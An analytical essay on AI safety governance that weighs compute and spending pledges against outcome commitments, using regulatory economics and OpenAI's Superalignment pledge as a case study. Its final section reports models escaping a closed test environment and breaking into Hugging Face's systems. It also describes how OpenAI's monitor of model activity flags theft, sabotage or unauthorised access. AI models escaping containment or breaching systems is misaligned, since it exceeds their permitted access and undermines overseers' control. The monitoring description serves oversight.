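# Spending pledges and outcome commitments as ways to bind AI developers

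## Promises about means and promises about results

In its blog post *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI made a promise about means. Over four years, it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, made a promise about results in May 2024, when they agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand.

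OpenAI made a spending pledge, a promise to devote a stated amount or share of compute, staff or money to safety work. The Seoul signatories made an outcome commitment, a promise that a stated result will hold, or that development will stop or change if it does not. Developers usually put outcome commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers a duty under such a policy. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, or security for its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). A developer that promises to stop training or release at a threshold until stated safeguards exist has promised a capability-conditional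 pause.

The practical difference lies in who bears the loss if the research fails. Beside its compute pledge, OpenAI set itself a goal about results, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and admitted that success was not guaranteed. It attached no consequence to missing the goal. Four years of failed experiments would have left the spending pledge intact and cost the company only the compute, whereas under an outcome commitment the same failure could cost it a model. A company controls what it buys far better than what it discovers, so it is easy to see why OpenAI pledged the input and only hoped for the result. (Control did not guarantee delivery either: Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen sources, that the team never received the compute.)

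### From money to lower risk

Safety spending can reduce risk, but only through several steps. The money pays for staff and for the compute they use in research. Some of that research produces safeguards, or evidence about whether existing safeguards work. If the safeguards work on a real model, the risk from that model falls.

A developer can make a promise about any link in the chain from money to risk. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). A developer that agreed would be making a promise about money. OpenAI's 20% pledge was about compute, and its four-year goal was about research. A developer that agrees to secure its weights before it trains the next model is making a promise about safeguards, and the Seoul thresholds concern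 risk itself. The further along the chain a promise is, the less can go wrong between keeping it and being safer, but the harder it is for outsiders to check. Much of the disagreement over spending pledges and outcome commitments is about how to balance these two concerns.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled this chain. A lab divides its compute among customers, capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) and safety (research or testing that aims to reduce risk rather than make models more capable). Safety compute builds up a stock of knowledge, which scales down the hazard, the monthly probability of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. In the starting case, 45 percent of compute goes to customers, 50 percent to capabilities research and 5 percent to safety. AI goes from automating coding to outdoing the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent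 chance of catastrophe during that time. If the lab shifts compute from customers to safety and uses more of its safety compute early, the chance falls to 51 percent. Gan based the scenario on risk judgments, so the numbers illustrate how the links would fit together but are not evidence of how strong the links are.

The model is more useful for showing where the wording of pledges is ambiguous. If a lab takes the extra compute for safety from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it takes the compute from capabilities research, progress slows. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends more time at each dangerous level. Gan separates state risk, which accumulates every month a lab stays at a given capability, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability, however fast or slow. Slowing down increases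 state risk but does not change step risk. "20% for safety" therefore describes at least two quite different policies, and OpenAI did not specify which it intended.

### What counts as a result

Scholars of regulation distinguish three kinds of standard. A means standard, also called a design or technology-based standard, prescribes what a firm must do or use. A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management standard requires a firm to analyse its risks, write a plan and, in some versions, follow it.

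*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a Harvard workshop where regulators and academics came to see means and performance standards as the ends of a spectrum. One reason is that some required results are much closer than others to the ultimate goal. A rule forbidding injuries from plane crashes would leave firms almost free to choose their methods. A rule requiring an aircraft to have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly also specifies a result, but it gives firms much less choice. Regulators sometimes write performance standards so narrow that only one machine design can meet them.

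Many outcome commitments are what a regulator would call means standards. Suppose a developer promises to apply a named security standard before it trains any model above some capability threshold. This is an outcome commitment because development stops if the condition isn't met. But the developer has promised to take particular measures, and it would have kept its promise even if someone stole the weights the next day. Only a limit on the risk or harm itself is fully a performance standard.

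| Link in the chain | A promise attached to it | Regulatory type |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A third of the research budget goes to safety | Means |
| Compute | 20% of compute goes to alignment research | Means |
| Planning | The developer assesses its risks and publishes thresholds | Management |
| Safeguards | The developer applies a named security standard | Means |
| Safeguards | A hired team of attackers fails to steal the weights | Performance, at some distance from harm |
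| Risk | The chance of catastrophe from a model stays under a stated figure | Pure performance |

The Seoul text has three headings that each begin with the word "Outcome", but most of the commitments under them are about planning. The companies will assess risks, set thresholds, explain how they will choose safeguards, assign roles and report publicly on their progress. They also promise to "continually invest" in their ability to do these things, which is a spending pledge without an amount, and to provide "sufficient resources". Only one sentence, about not developing or deploying a model, limits risk, and the UK government said when it announced the agreement that this would apply only in "the most extreme circumstances".

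Even that sentence is less of a performance standard than it looks, because the companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and also assess whether the remaining risk falls below them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make the thresholds in its framework measurable and enforceable from outside, and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

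### Planning, acting and output

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide a firm's activity into three stages: planning, acting and output. Management standards apply to planning, means standards to acting, and performance standards to output, which includes the harm a firm does as well as the goods it sells. One of their examples of a management standard is the American meat and poultry rules of 1996. Each plant must identify the points where contamination could get in, set its own limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The government doesn't prescribe particular equipment.

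Coglianese and Lazer argue that any of these approaches would work equally well if governments could research, monitor and enforce at no cost. Since they cannot, each approach suits different conditions. Performance standards require outputs that are cheap to measure, or a cheap proxy that tracks them closely. When this requirement is met, they are generally the most economical choice, because each firm can look for its own least costly method. Means standards require similar firms and stable technology, so that the government can find a good method once and prescribe it to everyone for years.

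When outputs are costly to measure and firms also differ or keep changing, rules about means and rules about results both work poorly, and Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management standards. The firm knows its own process better than any inspector does, so under these standards the government lets it write the plan and polices how it does the planning.

The difficulty is that a firm may have no motive to plan or to carry out its plan, which Coglianese and Lazer show in a small model. Write $C_p$ for the cost of planning, $M$ for what the firm gains or loses by carrying out the plan, and $E(M)$ for the value of $M$ it expects before planning. A firm left to itself plans if $E(M) > C_p$ and carries out the plan if $M > 0$. If planning isn't worth its cost to the firm but the resulting plan would be profitable, a penalty for failing to plan is enough. If the plan itself would lose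 the firm money, the government has to enforce implementation too. Coglianese and Lazer think the worst case, in which neither planning nor implementation is profitable, is probably the most common.

Enforcing implementation can have the side effect of discouraging firms from planning. In their example, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will turn up a way to save $1 million. The expected gain, $E(M)$, is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will turn up something good for the public that the regulator will force the firm to carry out at a cost of $2 million. $E(M)$ drops to minus $100,000, so the firm decides not to plan.

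A developer that has promised to pause if its tests reveal a dangerous capability has the same incentive to test less hard, and a firmer promise strengthens that incentive. Coglianese and Lazer's remedy is to require the search itself and make it transparent to the regulator. The Frontier Act, a bill before the US Congress, takes roughly this approach. According to Hashim's July 2026 description in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the bill would require larger developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an independent audit every year. Voluntary frameworks have no comparable enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer remark that, without enforcement, some firms in voluntary environmental programmes will be tempted to take the benefits of joining while continuing to pollute.

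### When an input can stand in for the result

In a footnote to the same article, Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator who wants to limit carbon dioxide does not need a detector on every chimney, because the fuel burned predicts the carbon dioxide emitted. They count this as measuring the output, even though the regulator looks only at an input. If safety spending predicted safety as well as fuel predicts carbon dioxide, the difference between spending pledges and outcome commitments would matter much less, and a spending pledge would be the cheaper way to get the same result.

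Safety compute does not seem to be a reliable proxy for safety in the way that fuel is for emissions. Chemistry fixes how much a given amount of fuel emits, at any plant and in any year, but there is no fixed rate at which chip-hours produce safety. One experiment may produce a method that every developer adopts, while a thousand others may produce nothing. In Gan's model, extra safety compute adds relatively little if much of the progress in safety would have happened without it, and nobody knows in advance whether it would have. Risk also depends on how capable the models are, so a developer that keeps making its models more capable could hold its safety share of compute steady for years while the danger grew.

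Labelling is also a problem. Coal is easy to identify, but much research could be recorded as either safety or capabilities work, and Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that would still work if companies adjusted or reframed their work to avoid the capabilities label. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort activities by their true effect, and chose to err towards classifying activities as capabilities work.

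The blogger ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, comes closest to arguing from evidence for a particular share. Safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of a nuclear plant, so ptd proposes that developers give 25 percent of their compute to safety once models reach a certain score on ECI, a composite measure of model capability. The analogy probably reverses cause and effect. Builders of nuclear plants have to meet requirements for how the plant must behave in an accident, and the safety share is the cost of meeting them. A company that spent a quarter of its budget on safety without any such requirements might not resemble the nuclear plants in any respect except the share spent. Still, ptd presents the figure as a middle-ground demand that could set a precedent, and a memorable round number may be useful for that purpose.

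The comparison with fuel works better for capability. Drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) summarizes why development costs and training compute appeal to regulators. Both correlate with capabilities and risks, can be quantified early on, and can be verified by outsiders. The EU's AI Act already relies on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

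The promise about inputs that best predicts results may therefore be a promise to spend less on capabilities research, rather than more on safety. Even here, the relationship between inputs and results is far from fixed. Gan assumes that halving the share of compute for capabilities research would slow progress only to about 71 percent of its previous pace. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that better software lets developers get more out of the same chips. If a rule delays training runs but doesn't restrict software research, unused improvements accumulate and may cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes.

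### Rewarding the task that can be measured

A useful measure of performance can still be a bad target. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to put more effort into teaching basic skills and less into encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardised tests do not capture.

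A toy version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with invented numbers, shows how rewarding only measurable work can backfire. A safety group has 10 units of effort that it gives willingly. It can spend them on running and logging safety experiments, which outsiders can count, or on finding out whether the safeguards would stop a truly dangerous model, which outsiders cannot observe. Both jobs are essential, so the value to the public is the product of the two amounts. With no reward for either job, the group does not mind how it divides its effort, and an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the group is paid for each unit outsiders can count, it works harder, say 14 units in all, but it spends all 14 on the experiments because effort on the other job earns no payment. The value falls to 14 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if a vital task cannot be measured and competes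 for the same effort, the best reward for the measurable task is none.

Tasks seldom compete so completely. For the intermediate cases Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward on the measured task, which, if the measurement is free of error, comes to

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes burdensome by itself. Suppose $B_1 = 3$ and $B_2 = 4$. If the tasks do not interfere, $C_{12}$ is zero and the best reward is 3, the full value of the measured work. If the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is one half, the best reward falls to 1, and at three quarters it reaches zero. A negative ratio means that effort on one task makes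 the other easier, and the reward should then exceed 3.

The value of a spending pledge depends largely on whether the work it measures also helps with the safety work it doesn't measure. If running more safety experiments teaches a developer where its safeguards are weak, then pressing it to run more of them helps with both. The pressure does harm if the developer fills its quota with whatever experiments are easiest to run, and this takes up the time of people who could have asked harder questions. Outcome commitments carry a similar risk. A developer that may release a model once it passes certain tests has a strong incentive to work on passing those tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that met emission limits only under test conditions.

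The toy case depends on those 10 units of willing effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will make some effort even for a fixed wage. Whether AI developers resemble such people is disputed, and the case for leaving measured safety work unrewarded is no stronger than the assumption that they would do a fair amount of it anyway. The model also assumes that only one party pays for the work, but developers are paid by several, including customers who pay for capability whatever the public decides to reward.

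Another way to draw effort to a task that nobody can measure is to reduce the reward for competing tasks or restrict them directly. In their article, Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why firms are strictest about outside activities for employees whose performance is hard to judge. The same reasoning supports capping AI capabilities research and leaving the developer to decide what good safety research looks like.

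### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI looks like a case for management standards under Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions. The output that matters most is hard to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for third-party audits because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims. The industry is also changing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, five labs made up the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and OpenAI was committed to roughly tripling its compute spending in 2026, to about $50 billion.

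A management standard, though, depends on how well inspectors can judge the plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government report which found that American meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate safety plans, and a plan for handling microbes in a meat plant is much easier to judge than one for handling an AI system that may outperform its examiners. Vague wording makes this worse, because neither the firm nor the inspector can be sure what would break a rule that requires "appropriate" measures. But a precise rule takes away the flexibility that was the reason for choosing a management standard.

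The case for means standards is stronger than the pace of change suggests. Differences between firms are less of a problem for a regulator overseeing five developers than for one overseeing thousands of plants, because it could write a separate rule for each developer. Participants in the Harvard workshop thought that design standards might be preferable where the stakes are high and existing technology works well. Security for model weights plausibly meets both conditions. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent, did not meet them when OpenAI made its pledge. The company wrote in the same post that it had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI, so a regulator would have had no method to prescribe.

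Compute is the means that outsiders can best observe. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes the company's own figures for how it allocates compute. Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a developer regularly reports how it divides its compute and an outside auditor checks the reports. These disclosures would make a rule about compute enforceable. The doubt raised in the carbon dioxide footnote would still apply, because what auditors can count may not predict the results that people want.

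Performance standards are the most attractive option in principle because they limit risk directly and still apply when changes in technology would make a prescriptive rule obsolete. But nobody can measure the probability of a rare catastrophe by observing that it hasn't happened. Firms have to estimate it with models, and one participant in the workshop worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely arranges its assumptions and data until its own approach looks safe. The counterpart in AI is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is normally written by the company that wants to use the system. More immediate results are easier to test, such as whether a model can carry out a particular dangerous task or whether a filter blocks a particular request. A limit on those results is a workable performance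 standard, but it is some distance from the harm itself and is subject to the multitask problem.

How a promise is classified therefore depends on which link of the chain one has in mind, and a promise about one link often needs the support of a promise about another. Lifland points out that a developer without the safeguards it promised has to stop some use of compute, such as all training runs above a certain size, until the safeguards are in place. Somebody then has to confirm that none of its data centres is doing such a run. The think tank IFP includes the connection in its definition of pacing, the deliberate delay of the date at which AI of a given capability arrives. Under its proposal, once automated AI research passed a risk threshold, policy would push developers to move compute and talent from the risky work to serving users or making further automation safer.

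## A promised share of compute or budget

OpenAI worded its Superalignment pledge in two ways in its announcement of 5 July 2023. In the summary at the top, it said it was starting a new team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and would give "this effort" a fifth of the compute it had secured so far. Further down, it pledged the same fifth, over a period of four years, to work on "the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

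Someone who read only the summary would expect the compute to go to the team. In the longer version, the compute is for work on a problem by several groups, including the team. A year later, OpenAI relied on that difference to argue that it was still keeping its promise.

A complete spending pledge has six parts: the resource, the total it is a share of, the period, the recipient, the kind of work that counts, and what happens after a breach. OpenAI specified some of these more carefully than others.

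| Part | What OpenAI specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Which chips, and in what unit |
| Total | Compute "secured to date" | How much that was |
| Period | Four years | How much was due in each year |
| Recipient | A problem, with one new team in the lead | How much the team itself would get |
| What counts | Superintelligence alignment | Who decides whether a project qualifies |
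| Breach | Nothing | What anyone could demand if the compute never came |

### How the gaps work

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a company that promised a fifth of its chips without specifying a unit could hand over the slowest fifth, which would provide less than a fifth of its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* accounts for these differences by converting every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on its rated speed for 8-bit operations.

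The total caused more confusion. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike that summer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked what "secured to date" covered. Leike answered that it meant everything OpenAI had access to then, plus everything it had ordered. Later purchases therefore don't add to it. Yet Wiblin had introduced the pledge as more than 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it included future purchases. Both descriptions made the promise sound bigger than it was, and a company has little reason to correct that kind of mistake.

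The pledge covered a fixed period but set no interim amounts. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team meant to solve the problem by mid-2027. Until then, OpenAI could give alignment almost no compute for a year and still be consistent with the pledge, provided it made up the difference later. Waiting could also be justified. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale, and that the team would want much more compute once it had built an automated researcher to run heavily. Gan's model instead suggests that a lab should use more of its safety compute near the start, because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Since both arguments are reasonable, it is hard for an outsider to tell a sensible delay from a broken promise.

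Leike left open which team would receive the compute. He told Filan it was going "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was more explicit with Wiblin, who had remarked that the new team might have the most compute per person anywhere. Leike thought this was the wrong way to look at it, because the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". His team might develop a method, and another team that was better at running things at scale might use most of the compute. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it also means OpenAI could keep its pledge while giving a team very little compute, as long as others in the company used the rest on the same problem.

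OpenAI did draw one boundary around the work that counts, by describing the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks. But it named nobody who would apply this boundary to actual projects. The boundary between safety and capabilities research is harder to draw, and matters most to an auditor.

OpenAI did not say what it would owe if it fell short. Leike cited the fact that the pledge was voluntary as evidence of good faith, saying "Nobody forced them to." Because it was voluntary, nobody outside the company could easily enforce it, though such promises are sometimes legally enforceable.

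### What the team received

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never came close to getting 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in some of the decisions.

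One of these sources told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20 percent, so the researchers whose work depended on the promise knew little more about its terms than the public did. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for compute. If so, the pledge did little by itself to secure compute, and the team's allocation depended on office politics, as other teams' allocations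 did.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But two former employees have described a shortage publicly. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. People who knew more had a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing its paperwork.

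According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which drew on internal documents, the team received only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. If the percentage refers to chips, the age of the hardware suggests that the team's share of useful computing was even lower.

Even this figure does not prove a breach, because the most lenient schedule that Kahn's source described provided one or two percent in the early years and most of the compute at the end. That schedule is hard to believe, however, because OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year period.

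### OpenAI's version

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Their wording also left out "secured to date". If the answer was yes, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking, and they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

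OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a letter that the company would keep its promise to put 20 percent of its computing resources into safety-related research over several years, NDTV reported. OpenAI maintained in the letter that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this on X the next day, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company".

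OpenAI has a good case that it promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment in general, not for the Superalignment team alone. The 2023 announcement mentions many teams, and Leike had told two interviewers that the compute was for the problem, at a time when he had good reason to want it for his own group. Kahn's sources knew how much the Superalignment team got, but they may not have known how much compute every other team was using on the same problem.

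There was also a case for breaking up the team, since people who study how to control AI may well do better work beside the people who build it. OpenAI said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* partly defends the change but grants that critics had good reason for doubt. After Leike's departure, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and they put more weight on examining models under development than on theories about future ones.

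OpenAI's case is much weaker on which work counts toward the pledge. In 2023 it promised compute for aligning superintelligence and said this was in addition to its other safety work. By 2024 it was describing the pledge as covering safety in general. If all the company's safety work counts, including filters against misuse of ChatGPT, then some of the promised 20 percent was already in use when OpenAI announced the pledge, and the pledge added that much less compute.

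OpenAI still has until mid-2027 to meet its four-year pledge. It could settle most of the argument by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment.

### What growth does to a fixed amount

Even if OpenAI had delivered all of the promised compute on time, it would have been a small part of what the company was using by the end of the pledge period. Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute when it promises 20 percent over four years, and its use triples each year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows the share of the firm's compute use that would go to safety under four readings of the promise.

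| Reading of "20% over four years" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 units |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units |
| A fifth of each year's use | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units |

The most generous reading of the promise gives safety forty times as much compute as the least generous. Part of the gap arises because "compute" can mean either machines or the work they do. A firm that sets aside a fifth of its original chips for four years supplies 20 units every year, while one that treats the promise as a fixed number of chip-hours, equal to a fifth of one year's use, supplies 20 units in total. The rest comes from growth in the firm's compute use. If use multiplies by $g$ each year, a fixed allocation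 that starts as a share $p$ of the total is a share $p/g^{\,n-1}$ in year $n$.

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and a projected 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the projected 2025 capacity. These figures understate the growth in computing power because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, which would reduce the original fifth to 1.25 percent after two years.

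Counting purchase orders would make the pledge somewhat larger. Even if OpenAI had already ordered everything it was running by the end of 2024, which probably overestimates its orders, a fifth of its secured compute would be 0.12 gigawatts, or only about 6 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025.

A listener raised this problem with Wiblin within weeks of the announcement, asking whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would much more than triple. He was also fairly confident that the team could get more compute later if it had a good plan for using it. By the following spring, if Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI was refusing the team amounts of compute well below the 20 percent it had pledged.

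Leike's first point deserves more attention than his forecast. If aligning a superintelligent system takes a certain amount of research, however much everyone else spends on capabilities, then the absolute amount matters and a shrinking share does no harm. But if each new generation of models brings new dangers that safety researchers have to study on models of that size, a fixed amount covers less and less of the research needed. Gan assumes something close to the second view, since safety learning in his model depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. I suspect most pledges tend to be worded as shares because a share sounds like a statement about priorities, and readers take it that way even when the small print fixes an amount.

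Promising a share of current use avoids dilution, but it requires far more compute. In the example, the firm would have to give safety 540 units in the fourth year, more than five times all the compute it had when it made the promise. Its safety researchers might not have enough good experiments to use them all. A company therefore has reason to prefer promising a share of the compute it has "secured to date".

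### Why a third?

The best-known proposals for a share of spending call for more than OpenAI offered. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to allocate at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park in England for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. In their statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of a third and governments for at least the same proportion. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and several others signed both.

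Bengio and colleagues give good reasons for spending more on safety. By the estimates they cite, only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They argue that many safety problems, unlike capability problems, can't be solved by training bigger models, and that some may need breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. Bengio told reporters that the money was needed quickly because AI was advancing much faster than the precautions (Carrier Management, 2023). The Ditchley statement adds the economic argument that safety is a global public good. A developer that finds a way to make AI safer bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors, so it will tend to spend too little if left alone.

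None of this explains why the figure should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. Bengio and colleagues come closest to justifying it when they describe a third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. That would be literally true only if capabilities also took about a third and something else took the rest. The Logic noted at the time that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. A third looks like a compromise between parity and what a large group of signatories would support, though nobody involved has said so.

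An arbitrary safety share may work well enough. Gan compared rules that fix a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be with the best constant share someone could choose with that knowledge. The early rules did almost as well in the cases he tried, except when safety research also advanced capabilities. That exception matters because much real safety research probably advances capabilities too.

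The calls leave some of the same gaps as OpenAI's pledge. Bengio and colleagues count work on bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and society's resilience to AI attacks toward the one-third share, as well as work on controlling advanced systems. A company could therefore reach a third with very little of the research OpenAI had promised to fund. The English text of the Ditchley statement asks for "one third of their AI R&D" without naming a resource, while the Chinese text specifies research and development funds.

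The total that a fraction is taken from also matters more than the fraction itself. In Gan's starting allocation, customers use 45 percent of a lab's compute and all research uses the other 55 percent. A third of that research compute is about 18 percent of the lab's total, slightly less than a promise of 20 percent of all compute. Gan also cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier lab, where at least 73 percent of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research, a third would be about 24 percent of the total. Whether a third of research compute is a more demanding promise than 20 percent of all compute therefore depends on how much of its compute the lab sells.

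### Promising people or money instead

The calls for a third of the budget to go to safety would let a company spend the money on salaries, chips or grants to universities. A pledge of money has the advantage that companies already keep accounts and pay auditors to check them. But when a company owns or rents its own chips, its finance department decides what to charge the safety team for an hour of computing. By setting a high internal price, the company could report generous spending while the team ran few experiments.

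A fixed sum of money also holds its value slightly better than a fixed amount of compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective every year, so the same budget would buy about 2.7 times as much computing after three years. But the firm's own use in the example above grows 27-fold over those three years, so the safety budget would still fall far behind. A promised percentage of the firm's budget would keep up. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, and a fifth of that would be about $10 billion.

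Staff are easier for outsiders to count, at least roughly, because people announce where they work and when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". A headcount pledge could fail even if no manager decided to break it, because researchers, unlike chips, can resign. Those who care most about the work may be the first to leave when it is going badly.

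Developers can easily relabel existing staff as well. When OpenAI launched the Superalignment team, Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI was open about this and was also recruiting. But if it had pledged to put a certain number of people on the new team, the transfers would have partly met that pledge before it hired anyone. A headcount pledge therefore needs a starting figure to measure from.

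The main problem with promising a single input is that research needs several. The Superalignment team had people but not enough chips. Kahn's source said that the team published some research, including experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but that its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute. A company that promised only compute could also defeat the promise by leaving the team understaffed. This may change if Leike's plan to automate alignment research succeeds. He told Filan that the beauty of recruiting AI was that you only had to buy more chips to get more of it, and a promise of compute would then be nearly a promise of staff.

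### Does monitoring count?

The 20 percent figure appeared again at OpenAI in August 2026, in a different role. During a test in July, some of OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable of very dangerous hacking. In response, it paused some training and expanded its monitoring of models at work.

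OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors (the compute models use as they run), though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reported that the company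 would not bill customers for the added compute.

The 20 percent is a share of the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total compute. If a firm has 100 units of compute and monitors the work done on 40 of them, monitoring takes 8 units. Should those 8 units count towards a promise to devote a fifth of its compute to safety?

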